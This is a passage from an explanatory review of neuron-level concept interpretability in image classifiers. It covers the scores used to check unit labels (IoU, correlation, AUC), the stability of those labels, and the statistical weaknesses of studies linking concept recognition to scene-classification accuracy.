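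The figure of 52.57% for "snowy mountain" is the share of images collected for the other labels, such as "crosswalk" and "pillow", that also activated the snowy-mountain unit. (The case study words its definition differently, as the share of the label's own images that activate a different unit. But it says that it follows the earlier procedure, and Dalal and colleagues define the figure there as a response to other labels' images.)

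Activity in the unit is therefore weak evidence that a photograph shows a snowy mountain, for the same reason as with the Monarch neuron and the airplane unit. If one in ten photographs showed a snowy mountain, only about one in six of the photographs that activate the unit would show one.

The strength of the activation is much more informative. The threshold for "active" appears to be zero or near zero, because more than half of the other images activate the unit even though their median activation is only 0.23. The median for snowy mountains is 5.99, so a higher threshold would separate the two groups much better. The "cars" unit has no such gap. It passed the 80% rule, which ignores other images, but almost three quarters of those images activated it too. It is one of the three confirmed units that failed the statistical test.

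The labels also overlap with the classes the network learned. Six of the 32 confirmed units are labelled "snowy mountain", which is one of the ten scene classes. Units near a classifier's output are likely to respond to its classes, so these labels may reflect the training task more than a separate concept the network uses to recognise the scene.

Each of the 64 units produces a single number for the whole image instead of a feature map, and the case study's tests do not show which part of a photograph that number depends on. Finding out would require another experiment, such as covering parts of the photograph one at a time, as Zeiler and Fergus did. The result of 32 out of 64 is therefore not comparable with the share of convolutional units that Network Dissection counts as detectors.

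## How can a concept score or label be checked?

A good score should be highest for the right label, fall when the label is too narrow or too broad, and stay about the same on new images.

Suppose a unit is active on all images of dogs and no others. The test set has 1,000 images, of which 400 show an animal, 100 show a dog, and 10 show a poodle. Precision is the share of images activating the unit that fit the label. Recall is the share of images fitting the label that activate the unit.

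| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 100/100 = 1 | 100/100 = 1 | 100/100 = 1 |
| poodle | 10/100 = 0.1 | 10/10 = 1 | 10/100 = 0.1 |
| animal | 100/100 = 1 | 100/400 = 0.25 | 100/400 = 0.25 |

If "dog" is the correct label, precision is the same for "dog" and "animal", and recall is the same for "dog" and "poodle". Only IoU scores both "animal" and "poodle" lower than "dog". Because 1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1, IoU can never be higher than precision or recall.

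Many common checks measure only precision or only recall. Judges who look at a unit's strongest images, as in Zhou and colleagues' 2014 study, measure precision, so they would accept "animal" for this unit. The rule that 80% of a label's images must activate the unit, which Dalal and colleagues use, measures recall, so it would accept "poodle". (Papers disagree about the names. Oikarinen and colleagues swap them, because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity. The results below use the definitions given here.)

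A score depends on the images as well as the formula. If the only dogs in a probe dataset are poodles, "dog" and "poodle" get identical scores, and only photographs of other dogs can distinguish the two labels. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a label on one set of images and evaluating it on another.

### Which scores notice a wrong label?

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by corrupting the concept labels on images. In the missing labels test, they randomly deleted half the labels for a unit's correct concept, which imitates a description of the unit that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they randomly labelled other images until the concept had twice as many labels, which imitates a description that is too broad. They then counted how often each score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.001.

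Both tests used real units from vision and language models, and simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of units in both tests, with both real and simulated units. The table gives some of the results for real units.

| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.66% | 0.00% | Fail |
| Recall | 45.73% | 99.81% | Fail |
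| Accuracy | 23.79% | 70.37% | Fail |
| AUC (chance that the unit is more active on a concept image) | 52.81% | 99.99% | Fail |
| Difference in average activation | 59.81% | 99.34% | Fail |
| IoU | 93.62% | 99.81% | Pass |
| Pearson correlation | 99.41% | 99.92% | Pass |

Three other scores passed: cosine similarity, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The F1-score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU.

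Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images contain a concept and a unit is active on exactly those 10. If five of the labels are deleted, the IoU falls to 5/10 = 0.5. Accuracy, the share of images on which the unit and the label agree, only falls to 995/1,000 = 0.995, and the AUC to 0.997, because nearly all the images have neither the concept nor any activity. If only one image in 1,000 contained the concept, accuracy and AUC would fall too little to count.

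Deleting labels at random only roughly imitates a narrow label, because a subclass such as poodles is not a random sample of dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on ImageNet with real subclasses and superclasses from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. Some percentages changed a lot, but every score stayed on the same side of the 90% threshold.

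Real units may match their concepts much less well than the simulated ones, and random extra labels can raise a very low IoU. Oikarinen and colleagues show algebraically that this happens only if the IoU is already lower than the odds that an unlabelled pixel is active. For a unit active on 0.5% of pixels, these odds are about 0.005, so random additions would lower the IoU even for a label that barely passes Network Dissection's 0.04 cut-off. Additions that are not random, such as the leads and collars that often appear with dogs, could still raise the IoU.

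Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on units whose correct label is known, mostly output units such as the one that gives a classifier's score for "school bus". They used each score to rate every pairing of a unit with a label, then measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked highest, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation did best, at 0.88, while IoU reached 0.81, recall 0.80 and precision 0.67. IoU probably does worse than correlation because it needs an activation threshold, which discards the difference between strong and weak activity.

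Cosine similarity did nearly as well as correlation, at 0.87, but it has a serious flaw. Adding the same constant to all of a unit's activations makes no functional difference, because the next layer can subtract it. When Oikarinen and colleagues did this in one network, the result for cosine similarity fell almost to zero, while the other scores did not change. Correlation is therefore the best-supported choice, although hidden units may behave differently from output units.

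A score with a good formula is still unreliable if the images are poorly chosen. The greedy score of Xie and colleagues uses IoU but leaves out images without the concept, and it also favours concepts that cover a large area. Correlation also failed the extra labels test when half of the images were those that most strongly activated the unit.

In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no study with human judges that used a passing score, probably because recall takes more work to measure than precision. People can measure precision by looking only at images that activate the unit, but to measure recall they have to search all the other images for the concept, and most of those won't contain it.

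### Generating images from the label

Researchers can avoid this search by using an image generator to make as many examples of a concept as they want. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, used this approach to build a general test for labels. They put the label into a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of" a dog, and generated 50 images. They ran these images and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network, and averaged the unit's feature map to get one number per image.

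They then compared the two groups using the AUC, where chance is 0.5, and the difference in average activation, measured in standard deviations of the control group.

To check the test, Kopf and colleagues applied it to 50 output units in each of four ImageNet networks. The correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for randomly chosen names. Generated images activated the units slightly more than real photographs of the same class, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. These results are good evidence that the test can reject a completely wrong label, but they don't show that it can reject a nearly correct one.

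The main comparison used 50 hidden units from the second-to-last layer of each network. The methods compared included CLIP-Dissect, INVERT (which picks the annotated label with the highest AUC) and MILAN (which generates a free-form description with a captioning model). The table gives the average AUC for the convolutional networks.

| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
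| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MILAN's labels do little better than random ones. This may be partly because MILAN often produces labels such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which are hard for the image generator to turn into a picture. INVERT has an advantage when labels are scored by AUC, because it also chooses them by AUC. In all four networks, CLIP-Dissect did better than INVERT on the difference in average activation.

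Every method also scored lower in the early layers of ResNet-18. This could mean that the labels there are worse, or that simple patterns are harder to name and draw.

CoSy's main weakness is that it can't detect a label that is too narrow. In the earlier example, the unit is active on all dogs, and the 1,000 photographs can serve as the control set. If every dog activates the unit equally and ties count as half, generated dogs activate it more than the 900 photographs without dogs and tie with the other 100, so the AUC is 0.95. Generated poodles give the same result, so "poodle" also gets 0.95. The broader label "animal" gets only 0.58 if a quarter of the generated animals are dogs.

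Replacing the AUC with IoU would not solve this. CoSy treats only the 50 generated images as examples of the label, so the 100 images of real dogs in the control set count as false alarms. The IoU would be 50/150 = 0.33 for both the correct label and "poodle". Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that such tests should not be used alone. They suggest using another model to identify which control images contain the concept, or measuring recall with generated images and precision with human judges and combining the two in an F1-score.

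Kopf and colleagues claim their checks "guarantee" a reliable evaluation, which is too strong given this weakness. They also call CoSy's role preliminary and ask for more definitions of a good label, which seems closer to the truth. CoSy works well for finding labels that are wrong or too broad.

### Would different images give the same label?

A label may win only because of which images happened to be in the probe dataset. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, from December 2025, gives a mathematical limit on how far this can mislead. It assumes that the list of candidate concepts is finite and that the probe images are an independent random sample from the population of interest. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every concept's measured score is within r of its true score in that population. For IoU,

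r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

where |C| is the number of candidate concepts and n is the number of images that contain the concept or activate the unit. In the worst case, the chosen label's measured score is too high by r and the best label's is too low by r, so the chosen label's true score is at most 2r below the best.

This guarantee is weak for the scores that Network Dissection usually produces. With Broden's 1,197 concepts, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, r is 0.023, so the chosen label could be 0.046 worse than the best one. If the best possible IoU is 0.05, the guarantee allows almost any label. Reducing the gap to 0.01 would take about 216,000 such images, more than three times Broden's total. Counting pixels instead of images wouldn't help, because neighbouring pixels are not independent. The real error is usually smaller than this worst case, but the formula can't be used to calculate how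 much smaller.

The assumption of random sampling is also doubtful for Broden, because it combines datasets made for different purposes and it is unclear what population they represent together.

The paper's simulations agree with the formula, in which errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Accuracy needed the fewest images to settle near its true value, while AUC and recall needed far more when the concept was rare. But accuracy is a poor guide to the right label because it depends so little on the few images that contain the concept. This is partly why it settles quickly, and it is also why it failed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests.

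The researchers measured stability directly by bootstrapping. They drew images at random from the probe dataset, allowing repeats, until they had a new dataset of the same size. They did this 100 times, ran the labelling method on each new dataset, and counted how often the method chose each label. The table gives averages over units in two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and the newer ConvNeXt-Base.

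| Network | Method | Runs won by the most common label | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Network Dissection | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Network Dissection | 27.8% | 6.99 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP-Dissect | 53.7% | 5.61 |

Labels from Network Dissection are fairly stable for ResNet-50 but not for ConvNeXt-Base, where a unit's most common label was assigned in just over a quarter of the runs. Some of this instability may be harmless, because near-synonyms are counted as different labels. Still, publishing a single label for a ConvNeXt unit would make it seem more certain than it is.

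The paper's remedy is to report a set of labels, starting with the most common and adding others in order of frequency until the set covers 95 of the 100 runs. If the right label were not in the set, at least 95 runs would have chosen a wrong one, which is very unlikely if a single run is usually correct. The paper's formula can't be quite right, because it gives a guarantee of zero when all 100 runs agree, but the argument above does not depend on it.

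The argument also assumes that the right concept is on the list and that its true score is clearly higher than every other concept's. A unit that responds equally to dogs and buses has no such concept. The proof treats the runs as independent, although they all reuse the same original images.

So the stability figures don't show what would happen with a different probe dataset. If all the dogs in the original are poodles, so are all the dogs in the 100 copies, and "poodle" could be a perfectly stable label. Oikarinen and colleagues mention a more worrying case from BERT, a language model, where neurons that looked interpretable from the examples that activated them most in one dataset seemed to do something completely different in another.

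### Does a good match show that a unit represents a concept?

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, a critique by the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, sets a higher standard than any of these tests. Under this standard, a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or changing the unit also takes away the concept's role in the prediction. Freiesleben argues that Network Dissection provides weak evidence for the first condition and none for the second.

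The critique points out that even the best units shown by Bau and colleagues have an IoU of only about 0.3, and that Bau and colleagues give no reason for setting the cut-off at 0.04. Few units pass that cut-off even in ResNet, the network with the most matches. More than one unit also usually matches the same concept, with up to 37 ResNet units matching "airplane".

The objection to the cut-off is fair, but some of the other figures are better than they look. If precision and recall are equal, an IoU of 0.3 means that both are 0.46, so 46% of the unit's activity is on the concept, not 30%. The activation threshold also limits the IoU to about 0.25 for a concept that covers 2% of the pixels.

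The word "few" is also debatable. Zhou, Bau and Torralba found that 32% of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and 38% of those in ResNet's passed the cut-off for object concepts alone. Most units still failed, and many that passed scored only slightly above the cut-off, which was very low.

Bau and colleagues have a good argument that the matches are not accidental. When they rotated a layer, replacing each unit with a mixture of all the units while keeping the layer's information intact, its units matched concepts less well. Individual units therefore correspond to concepts better than arbitrary mixtures do. According to the critique, Bau and colleagues also believe that networks can ultimately be broken down into a hierarchy of individual concepts. Overlap scores can't support that claim, because they don't show what the rest of the network does with a unit's output.

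More recent papers mostly avoid this claim. Oikarinen and colleagues consider a unit's effect on the output equally important, and say that leaving it out is perhaps the most significant limitation of their framework.

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations* is easier to misread because it examines whether a label captures a neuron's "underlying function". Mathematically, this means only that the label has a high similarity score with the neuron's activity, whereas Freiesleben's critique uses "function" to mean the neuron's role in the prediction. A label could therefore meet the paper's standard of faithfulness even if removing the neuron changed none of the network's predictions.

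## Are scenes with well-recognised concepts classified more accurately?

Scenes with well-recognised concepts were classified only slightly more accurately in the study that tested this most directly. Xie and colleagues calculated an average recognition score for each of 16 kinds of scene, and it had a correlation of 0.187 with how often the network classified that kind of scene correctly. Correlations were stronger when they separated distinctive concepts from common ones such as walls, but those results are much less certain than they look, because they rest on 16 data points and on cut-offs chosen to make a correlation as high as possible.

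### The 16-scene experiment

Xie and colleagues adapted their AlexNet from Places365 to ADE20K by continuing its training on every ADE20K scene class with at least 99 images, except a catch-all class for scenes that are hard to describe.

| | Scene classes and number of images |
|---|---|
| Indoors | bedroom (1,389), living room (697), bathroom (671), kitchen (652), dining room (412), conference room (168), hotel room (160), office (112), corridor (110), airport terminal (107), game room (99) |
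| Outdoors | street (2,038), skyscraper (320), highway (295), building facade (228), snowy mountain (132) |

The network trained on 60% of the images in each class and classified 74.9% of the remaining images correctly. This figure depends heavily on streets and bedrooms, which make up 45% of the images. Only about 40 test images showed game rooms, and an accuracy of 75% measured on 40 images has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

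Each class's recognition score was the average of the greedy search's scores for the 370 concepts in 50 random images from that class. These averages were compared with class accuracy.

Four classes (game room, airport terminal, corridor and office) had fewer than 50 test images, so some of their 50 sampled images must have come from the training set. The paper doesn't say whether class accuracy comes from the full test set or from the 50 sampled images. If it comes from the sample, the accuracies for these four classes are probably a little too high.

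A correlation of 0.187 means that average recognition accounts for about 3.5% of the variation in accuracy between scenes (0.187² = 0.035).

### Airport terminals and snowy mountains

Snowy mountains and skyscrapers did best on both measures. In snowy-mountain images, the concept "mountain" had an average score of 0.562. Recognising a mountain probably helps the network classify these images correctly, since the other 15 classes are rooms, roads and buildings.

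Airport terminals also had a high average recognition score but were hard for the network to classify. Floors and ceilings scored high (0.585 and 0.559), and each appeared in at least 45 of the 50 images. Nearly every indoor scene has both, so recognising them does little to distinguish an airport terminal from a corridor. Armchairs and shops are better clues and also scored well (0.555 and 0.548), but each appeared in only one of the 50 images.

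Xie and colleagues sensibly conclude from the two cases that it matters which concepts a network recognises. But the scores may be misleading, because the greedy score favours concepts that cover a large area. In skyscraper images, the sky scored 0.532 and skyscrapers only 0.407. Sky is about as generic outdoors as a ceiling is indoors, yet skyscrapers were among the easiest scenes to classify. A high average may therefore mainly reflect a few large, uniform regions in the scene.

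### Sparse concepts

The airport armchair is what Xie and colleagues call a sparse concept, which is one that appears in few images of a scene. They measure this with a concept's popularity in a scene:

P(c) = images of the scene that contain c / images sampled from the scene

Armchairs appeared in 1 of the 50 airport terminal images, a popularity of 0.02, while floors appeared in at least 45, a popularity of at least 0.9. In every scene class, most concepts appeared in fewer than 10 of the 50 images.

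They expected a scene to be easier to classify if it had few sparse concepts and many frequent, well-recognised ones. To test this, they plotted each scene's concepts, with average recognition on the horizontal axis and the number of images containing the concept on the vertical axis, and fitted a straight line. Suppose a scene has one concept that scores 0.2 and appears in 4 images, and another that scores 0.7 and appears in 24. The slope is (24 − 4)/(0.7 − 0.2) = 40. If the second concept appeared in only 9 images, the slope would be 10.

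The slopes were steeper for skyscrapers, snowy mountains and streets, and shallower for bedrooms, hotel rooms and dining rooms, whose contents vary more. Across the 16 scenes, the correlation between slope and accuracy was 0.444.

The slope is an odd test of the idea, because it doesn't measure how well the network recognises frequent concepts. A scene whose frequent concepts score 0.4 and whose rare ones score 0.1 can have the same slope as a scene where they score 0.8 and 0.5. The slope also depends on the concepts' area in the image. Mountains, sky and roads are frequent and large in outdoor photographs, so they would tend to produce a steep slope even if the network had learned nothing special about them. Counting the sparse concepts in each scene and comparing the count with accuracy would have been a simpler test.

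### Unique and misleading concepts

A frequent concept should help more if it appears in few kinds of scene. Xie and colleagues therefore define a concept's uniqueness:

U(c) = 1 − (scene classes in which c appears / all scene classes)

"Wall" appears in 15 of the 16 classes, so its uniqueness is 1 − 15/16 = 0.063.

| Concept | Scene classes | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 15 | 0.063 |
| Floor | 12 | 0.25 |
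| Door, plant, window, ceiling, picture | 11 | 0.3125 |
| Median concept | 1 | 0.9375 |

They call a concept "unique" in their analysis if its uniqueness is above a threshold α, and "misleading" if it is not. Many concepts with high uniqueness are simply rare, and 210 of the 370 appear in only one class. They therefore leave out any concept whose popularity is not above a second threshold, β. For each scene they average the scores of the remaining unique concepts and of the remaining misleading ones, and combine the two averages:

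S = (S_unique + 1 − S_misleading) / 2

For example, if a scene's unique concepts average 0.5 and its misleading ones average 0.3, the combined score is (0.5 + 1 − 0.3)/2 = 0.6.

The combined score had its highest correlation with accuracy, 0.521, at α = 0.55 and β = 0.4. At these thresholds, accuracy had a correlation of 0.454 with recognition of unique concepts and −0.528 with recognition of misleading concepts, so the combined score was no more strongly correlated with accuracy than recognition of misleading concepts alone.

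This threshold for calling a concept "unique" is low. A concept that appears in 7 of the 16 classes has a uniqueness of 1 − 7/16 = 0.5625 and still counts as unique.

The formula also ignores how often a concept appears in each class. Suppose pillows appear in 45 of the 50 bedroom images and in one image from each of seven other classes. That makes eight classes, so the uniqueness is 0.5 and "pillow" counts as misleading, although 45 of the 52 images with a pillow (87%) show bedrooms. An earlier definition, from *Semantic Clustering for Robust Fine-Grained Scene Recognition* (2016), avoids this problem by treating an object as discriminant for a scene if it is frequent in that scene and uncommon in all the others. By this definition, flowers, pots and price tags are better evidence for a flower shop than walls and floors.

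### How certain are the correlations?

With 16 scenes, even a fairly large correlation can arise by chance. The usual way to get a 95% interval for a correlation r is to convert it to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), and convert the results back. For r = 0.187 and n = 16, z is 0.189 and the margin is 0.544, so the interval runs from −0.34 to 0.62. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate negative relation, no relation or a fairly strong positive one.

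Xie and colleagues published p-values for the unique and misleading concepts but no intervals. The intervals in the table, and the p-values marked with an asterisk, are calculated from their correlations. A p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least as far from zero as the one observed if there is no real relation.

| Compared with class accuracy | Correlation | 95% interval | p-value |
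|---|---|---|---|
| Average recognition, all concepts | 0.187 | −0.34 to 0.62 | 0.49* |
| Slope of frequency against recognition | 0.444 | −0.07 to 0.77 | 0.085* |
| Recognition of unique concepts | 0.454 | −0.05 to 0.78 | 0.078 |
| Recognition of misleading concepts | −0.528 | −0.81 to −0.04 | 0.036 |
| Combined score | 0.521 | 0.03 to 0.81 | 0.04* |

Only the last two are significant at the usual 0.05 level, and a false positive would look much the same. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, simulated pairs of unrelated quantities. The falsely significant correlations ranged in size from about 0.5 to 0.75 with 15 data points, compared with 0.2 to 0.25 with 100. In a small sample, only a large correlation can be significant, so the size of −0.528 is not a reason to trust it.

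The choice of thresholds makes the problem worse. Xie and colleagues tried values of α and β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which gives up to 21 × 21 = 441 pairs, and reported p-values for the pair with the highest combined correlation. Makin and Orban de Xivry call this circular analysis, because it uses the same data to choose what to measure and then to test it. The published p-values are not corrected for this search. Correcting for only two tests would double the p-value of 0.036 to 0.072, which is no longer significant.

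The search amounted to fewer than 441 independent tests, because some pairs of thresholds leave no concepts to average and neighbouring pairs use nearly the same ones. But even with only ten independent tests, the chance of finding a combined correlation of 0.521 or more would be about one in six if there were no real relation. A fairer test would choose the thresholds on half of the scenes and measure the correlation on the other half, though eight scenes are too few for this to work well.

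The direction of the results doesn't depend on a single pair of thresholds, which counts in the study's favour. The correlation for unique concepts was positive at most thresholds, and the correlation for misleading concepts was moderately negative at most usable values of β when α was below 0.7. A coding error or an unusual threshold is therefore unlikely to explain the results. They could still be due to chance, because the correlations at all the threshold pairs use the same 16 accuracies.

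### Other reasons why some scenes are easier

Eleven of the 16 classes are indoors and five are outdoors, and this split alone could produce the main results. A concept found only outdoors can appear in at most five classes, so it always counts as unique at the chosen threshold, whereas one found only indoors can appear in up to eleven and may count as misleading. Outdoor scenes will therefore tend to have large unique concepts, such as mountains, and indoor scenes large misleading ones, such as floors. If the network also classifies outdoor scenes more accurately, both correlations would appear even if recognition has no effect on accuracy within either group. Makin and Orban de Xivry demonstrate this effect by moving two groups of uncorrelated data points apart, which creates a correlation in the pooled data.

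The published correlations hint at such a split. If the averages for unique and misleading concepts vary by similar amounts between scenes, the figures of 0.454, −0.528 and 0.521 imply a correlation of about −0.8 between the two averages. They would then be measuring nearly the same difference between scenes. Calculating the correlations for the 11 indoor classes alone would show how much of the effect remains.

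Class size is another possible explanation. The training set had about 1,220 photographs of streets but only 59 of game rooms and 64 of airport terminals. It also had nearly nine times as many bedrooms as hotel rooms. Training on such a set pushes a network towards answering "bedroom" when a photograph could show either, which lowers the accuracy for hotel rooms regardless of what its feature maps recognise. Airport terminals may have been hard to classify partly because the training set had so few.

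Class size cannot explain all the differences in accuracy, because snowy mountains had only 132 images and were among the best-classified scenes. Pretraining on Places365 may also have made up for some of the shortage of images. But Xie and colleagues do not adjust for class size, and with 16 scenes it would be hard to adjust for size, setting and area at once.

### Do common concepts mislead the network?

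Calling a concept "misleading" implies that it causes errors, but the study only measured a correlation. Xie and colleagues are mostly careful about this, writing that recognising such concepts "may be hindering" classification. In their abstract, however, they claim evidence that concept recognition "impacts decision making". To show this, they would need to change what the network recognises and see whether its answers change.

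They could also have compared images within one class. If well-recognised floors mislead the network, it should misclassify airport terminals more often when the floor scores highly. The 800 images already had scores for each concept, and this comparison would have held class size and setting constant. They plan to study common misclassifications and to cover up sparse concepts.

Zhou and colleagues had already done a similar experiment in 2014, with an AlexNet trained on 205 scene categories. They took images that the network classified correctly and removed annotated objects one at a time, always choosing the object whose removal least lowered the score for the correct scene. They stopped when the network misclassified the image, then looked at what was left in the last version it had classified correctly.

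| Scene | Objects left, and share of images |
|---|---|
| Bedroom | bed (87%), wall (28%), window (21%) |
| Art gallery | painting (81%), picture (58%) |
| Bookstore | bookcase (96%), books (68%), shelves (67%) |
| Amusement park | carousel (75%), ride (64%), roller coaster (50%) |

This is better evidence that distinctive objects matter more than common ones, because it comes from changing the image. The network could usually recognise a bedroom without its walls but seldom without its bed. This result doesn't show that walls are misleading, because the procedure would remove both unhelpful and harmful concepts early. If walls were misleading, removing them should raise the score for "bedroom", but Zhou and colleagues do not report how often that happened.

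They also found that training produces more units for objects that distinguish scenes. The number of units in the last pooled layer that detected an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how common the object is, and 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it is the most informative object. This fits the idea behind uniqueness, but it concerns which detectors a network has, not how accurately it classifies each scene.

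### Core concepts from a knowledge graph

Instead of calculating which concepts are distinctive, a researcher can look up which ones belong to a scene. Guan, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification*, do this with ConceptNet, a database of links between everyday concepts. They make two lists of "core concepts" for each scene:

- The broad list has every concept that ConceptNet links to the scene and that annotators marked in at least one of its images.
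- The narrow list keeps only the concepts that appear in a certain percentage of the scene's images. This percentage is as high as it can be without giving two scenes the same list. The scene's two most frequent concepts are also candidates, even if ConceptNet does not link them to the scene.

Their core concepts for a bedroom, for example, are bed, cabinet, armchair, floor, wall, nightstand and lamp. Xie and colleagues' formula, however, treats walls and floors as misleading.

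To find which concepts a network recognises in an image, Guan and colleagues compute the IoU between each unit's active region and each concept mask. In their main version, a concept counts as recognised if its IoU with some unit passes a threshold, which is the lowest of the units' best IoUs. They then compare the recognised concepts with the core list. Suppose the list is bed, lamp, nightstand and wall, and the network recognises bed, lamp and chair. The consistency score is the share of the list that the network recognised, or 2/4 = 0.5. The similarity score is the number of shared concepts divided by the number of distinct concepts in the two sets combined, or 2/5 = 0.4. The difference score is the number of recognised concepts that are not on the list divided by the length of the list, or 1/4 = 0.25.

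For a wrong answer, the test is whether the recognised concepts fit the predicted scene better than the true one. In one example, the network called a bedroom a utility room. The concepts it recognised included the armchair, floor and wall but not the bed. For a right answer, the test is whether the network recognised more of the true scene's core concepts than it did in images it got wrong. The table gives the consistency results for a ResNet-18 on ADE20K.

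| List of core concepts | Wrong answers that fit the predicted scene better | Core concepts recognised, right answers | Core concepts recognised, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 78.03% | 11.83% | 9.22% |
| Narrow | 50.32% | 49.60% | 44.13% |
| Scene's top ten concepts | 42.52% | 11.17% | 6.07% |

The last two columns come closest to an answer. They compare individual images, whereas Xie and colleagues compared whole classes. Recognising concepts goes with correct classification, but the gap is small. With the narrow list, the network recognised 49.60% of the core concepts when it classified an image correctly and 44.13% when it didn't. The top ten concepts, which don't rely on ConceptNet, gave a gap of almost the same size. Guan and colleagues give no margins of error.

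The explanation of wrong answers depends too much on the list to be convincing. With the broad list, 78% of wrong answers fit the predicted scene better, but with the narrow list the figure is about half. On the similarity score, the narrow list gives only 34%. (Some of the remaining cases may be ties, which count as failures.)

It is also doubtful that these scores measure recognition. ResNet-18's last convolutional layer has 512 units, so every object in a photograph has 512 chances to overlap with an active region. The recognised concepts may therefore be mostly a list of the larger objects in the photograph. Any network would find it hard to classify a bedroom photograph that doesn't show the bed, and that alone could make wrong answers go with fewer core concepts. Comparing the core concepts directly with the annotators' list of objects would show whether the units add any information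 to that list.

Guan and colleagues also used core concepts to improve accuracy. Adding a training objective that rewards the network for identifying them raised ResNet-18's accuracy by 3.27%. Their headline figure of 26.7% comes instead from training a new classifier (a support vector machine) on the network's hidden activations together with the three scores. This raised accuracy on ADE20K from 52.96% to 67.11%, a gain of 14.15 percentage points, or 26.7% of the original accuracy. On OpenSurfaces, which is annotated mainly with materials and colours, accuracy rose by only 3 points, from 29.26% to 32.27%.

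The 26.7% is weak evidence that recognising concepts makes a network more accurate. The three scores are calculated from concept masks, so the new classifier, as described, gets information from human annotations that the original network did not have. Guan and colleagues also don't report how the same classifier performs with the hidden activations alone, so we can't tell how much the concepts contributed.

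### Later tests

No preprint from 2025 or 2026 seems to directly replicate the 16-scene experiment. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* comes close to having the data for a replication. All ten of its scene classes are among the original 16, and its network, an InceptionV3, reached a validation accuracy of 92.71%. But it doesn't report accuracy for each class, so it can't show whether well-recognised concepts go with correct classification.

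The closest recent test used a different kind of model. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) studied LLaVA 1.5 and InternVL3.5, which answer written questions about images. They cut 2,392 single objects out of 1,004 photographs, put each on a grey background, and asked each model to choose the scene from eight options. With the whole photograph, the models chose correctly 96.2% and 97.0% of the time. With one object, accuracy fell to 58.6% for LLaVA and 53.4% for InternVL, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

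Vilas and colleagues then measured which objects helped most, using counts from ADE20K. An object's frequency, like popularity, is the share of the scene's images that contain it. Its specificity is the share of all images containing the object that come from that scene. Specificity is a better measure than uniqueness because a single pillow in a kitchen hardly changes it. They estimated the effect of each property with the others held fixed, including the object's size in the image. Each figure is how many times higher the odds of a correct answer were when a property rose by one standard deviation, calculated from the published coefficients.

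| Property | LLaVA | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Frequency | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Size | 1.7 | 1.8 |

These results support the idea that frequent, distinctive objects help most, and they are much more reliable than correlations across 16 classes. Some of the effect of specificity is unavoidable, because nobody could tell from a chair alone whether a scene is a kitchen or a living room. The results also make the indoor–outdoor explanation more plausible, since outdoor scenes were substantially easier for both models. They also confirm that size needs to be held fixed, which the 2017 study did not do.

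Specificity and frequency describe the objects, not how well a model recognises them. To measure recognition, Vilas and colleagues asked the models to choose each object's name from eight options. When LLaVA named the object correctly, it also got the scene right 65.6% of the time, compared with 41.8% when it named the object wrongly. For InternVL the figures were 60.4% and 31.0%. This link is much clearer than the one in the AlexNet study, but some of it may arise because a blurred or partly hidden object makes both questions harder. Even when the models chose a wrong name, which was always that of an object typical of a different scene, they still identified the right scene far more often than chance.

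## Do higher concept scores go with higher accuracy across networks and feature maps?

Networks with more concept detectors tend to be more accurate, but the two are only loosely related. Bau and colleagues showed that accuracy does not require these detectors by removing most of them from a network without changing any of its answers.

### Rotating a layer

They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205 and replaced each one with a weighted mixture of all 256. The weights came from a random rotation, a 256 × 256 table of numbers Q that changes the direction of a list of activations but not its length. Multiplying by the transpose Qᵀ undoes the rotation exactly. If f(x) is the layer's output for image x and g is the rest of the network, then

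g(Qᵀ(Q f(x))) = g(f(x))

so a network that first undoes the rotation gives the same answers as the original.

An example with two units shows how rotation affects the concepts. Suppose unit a has a value of 10 on lamps and 0 on everything else, and unit b has a value of 10 on beds and 0 on everything else. A 45° rotation replaces them with r₁ = (a + b)/√2 and r₂ = (b − a)/√2.

| What is at the position | a | b | r₁ | r₂ |
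|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 10 | 0 | 7.1 | −7.1 |
| Bed | 0 | 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Unit r₁ is now equally active on lamps and beds. If lamps and beds each cover 100 pixels, r₁'s IoU with either is 100/200 = 0.5, whereas units a and b each had an IoU of 1 with their own concept. Unit r₂ still picks out beds, but no unit picks out lamps.

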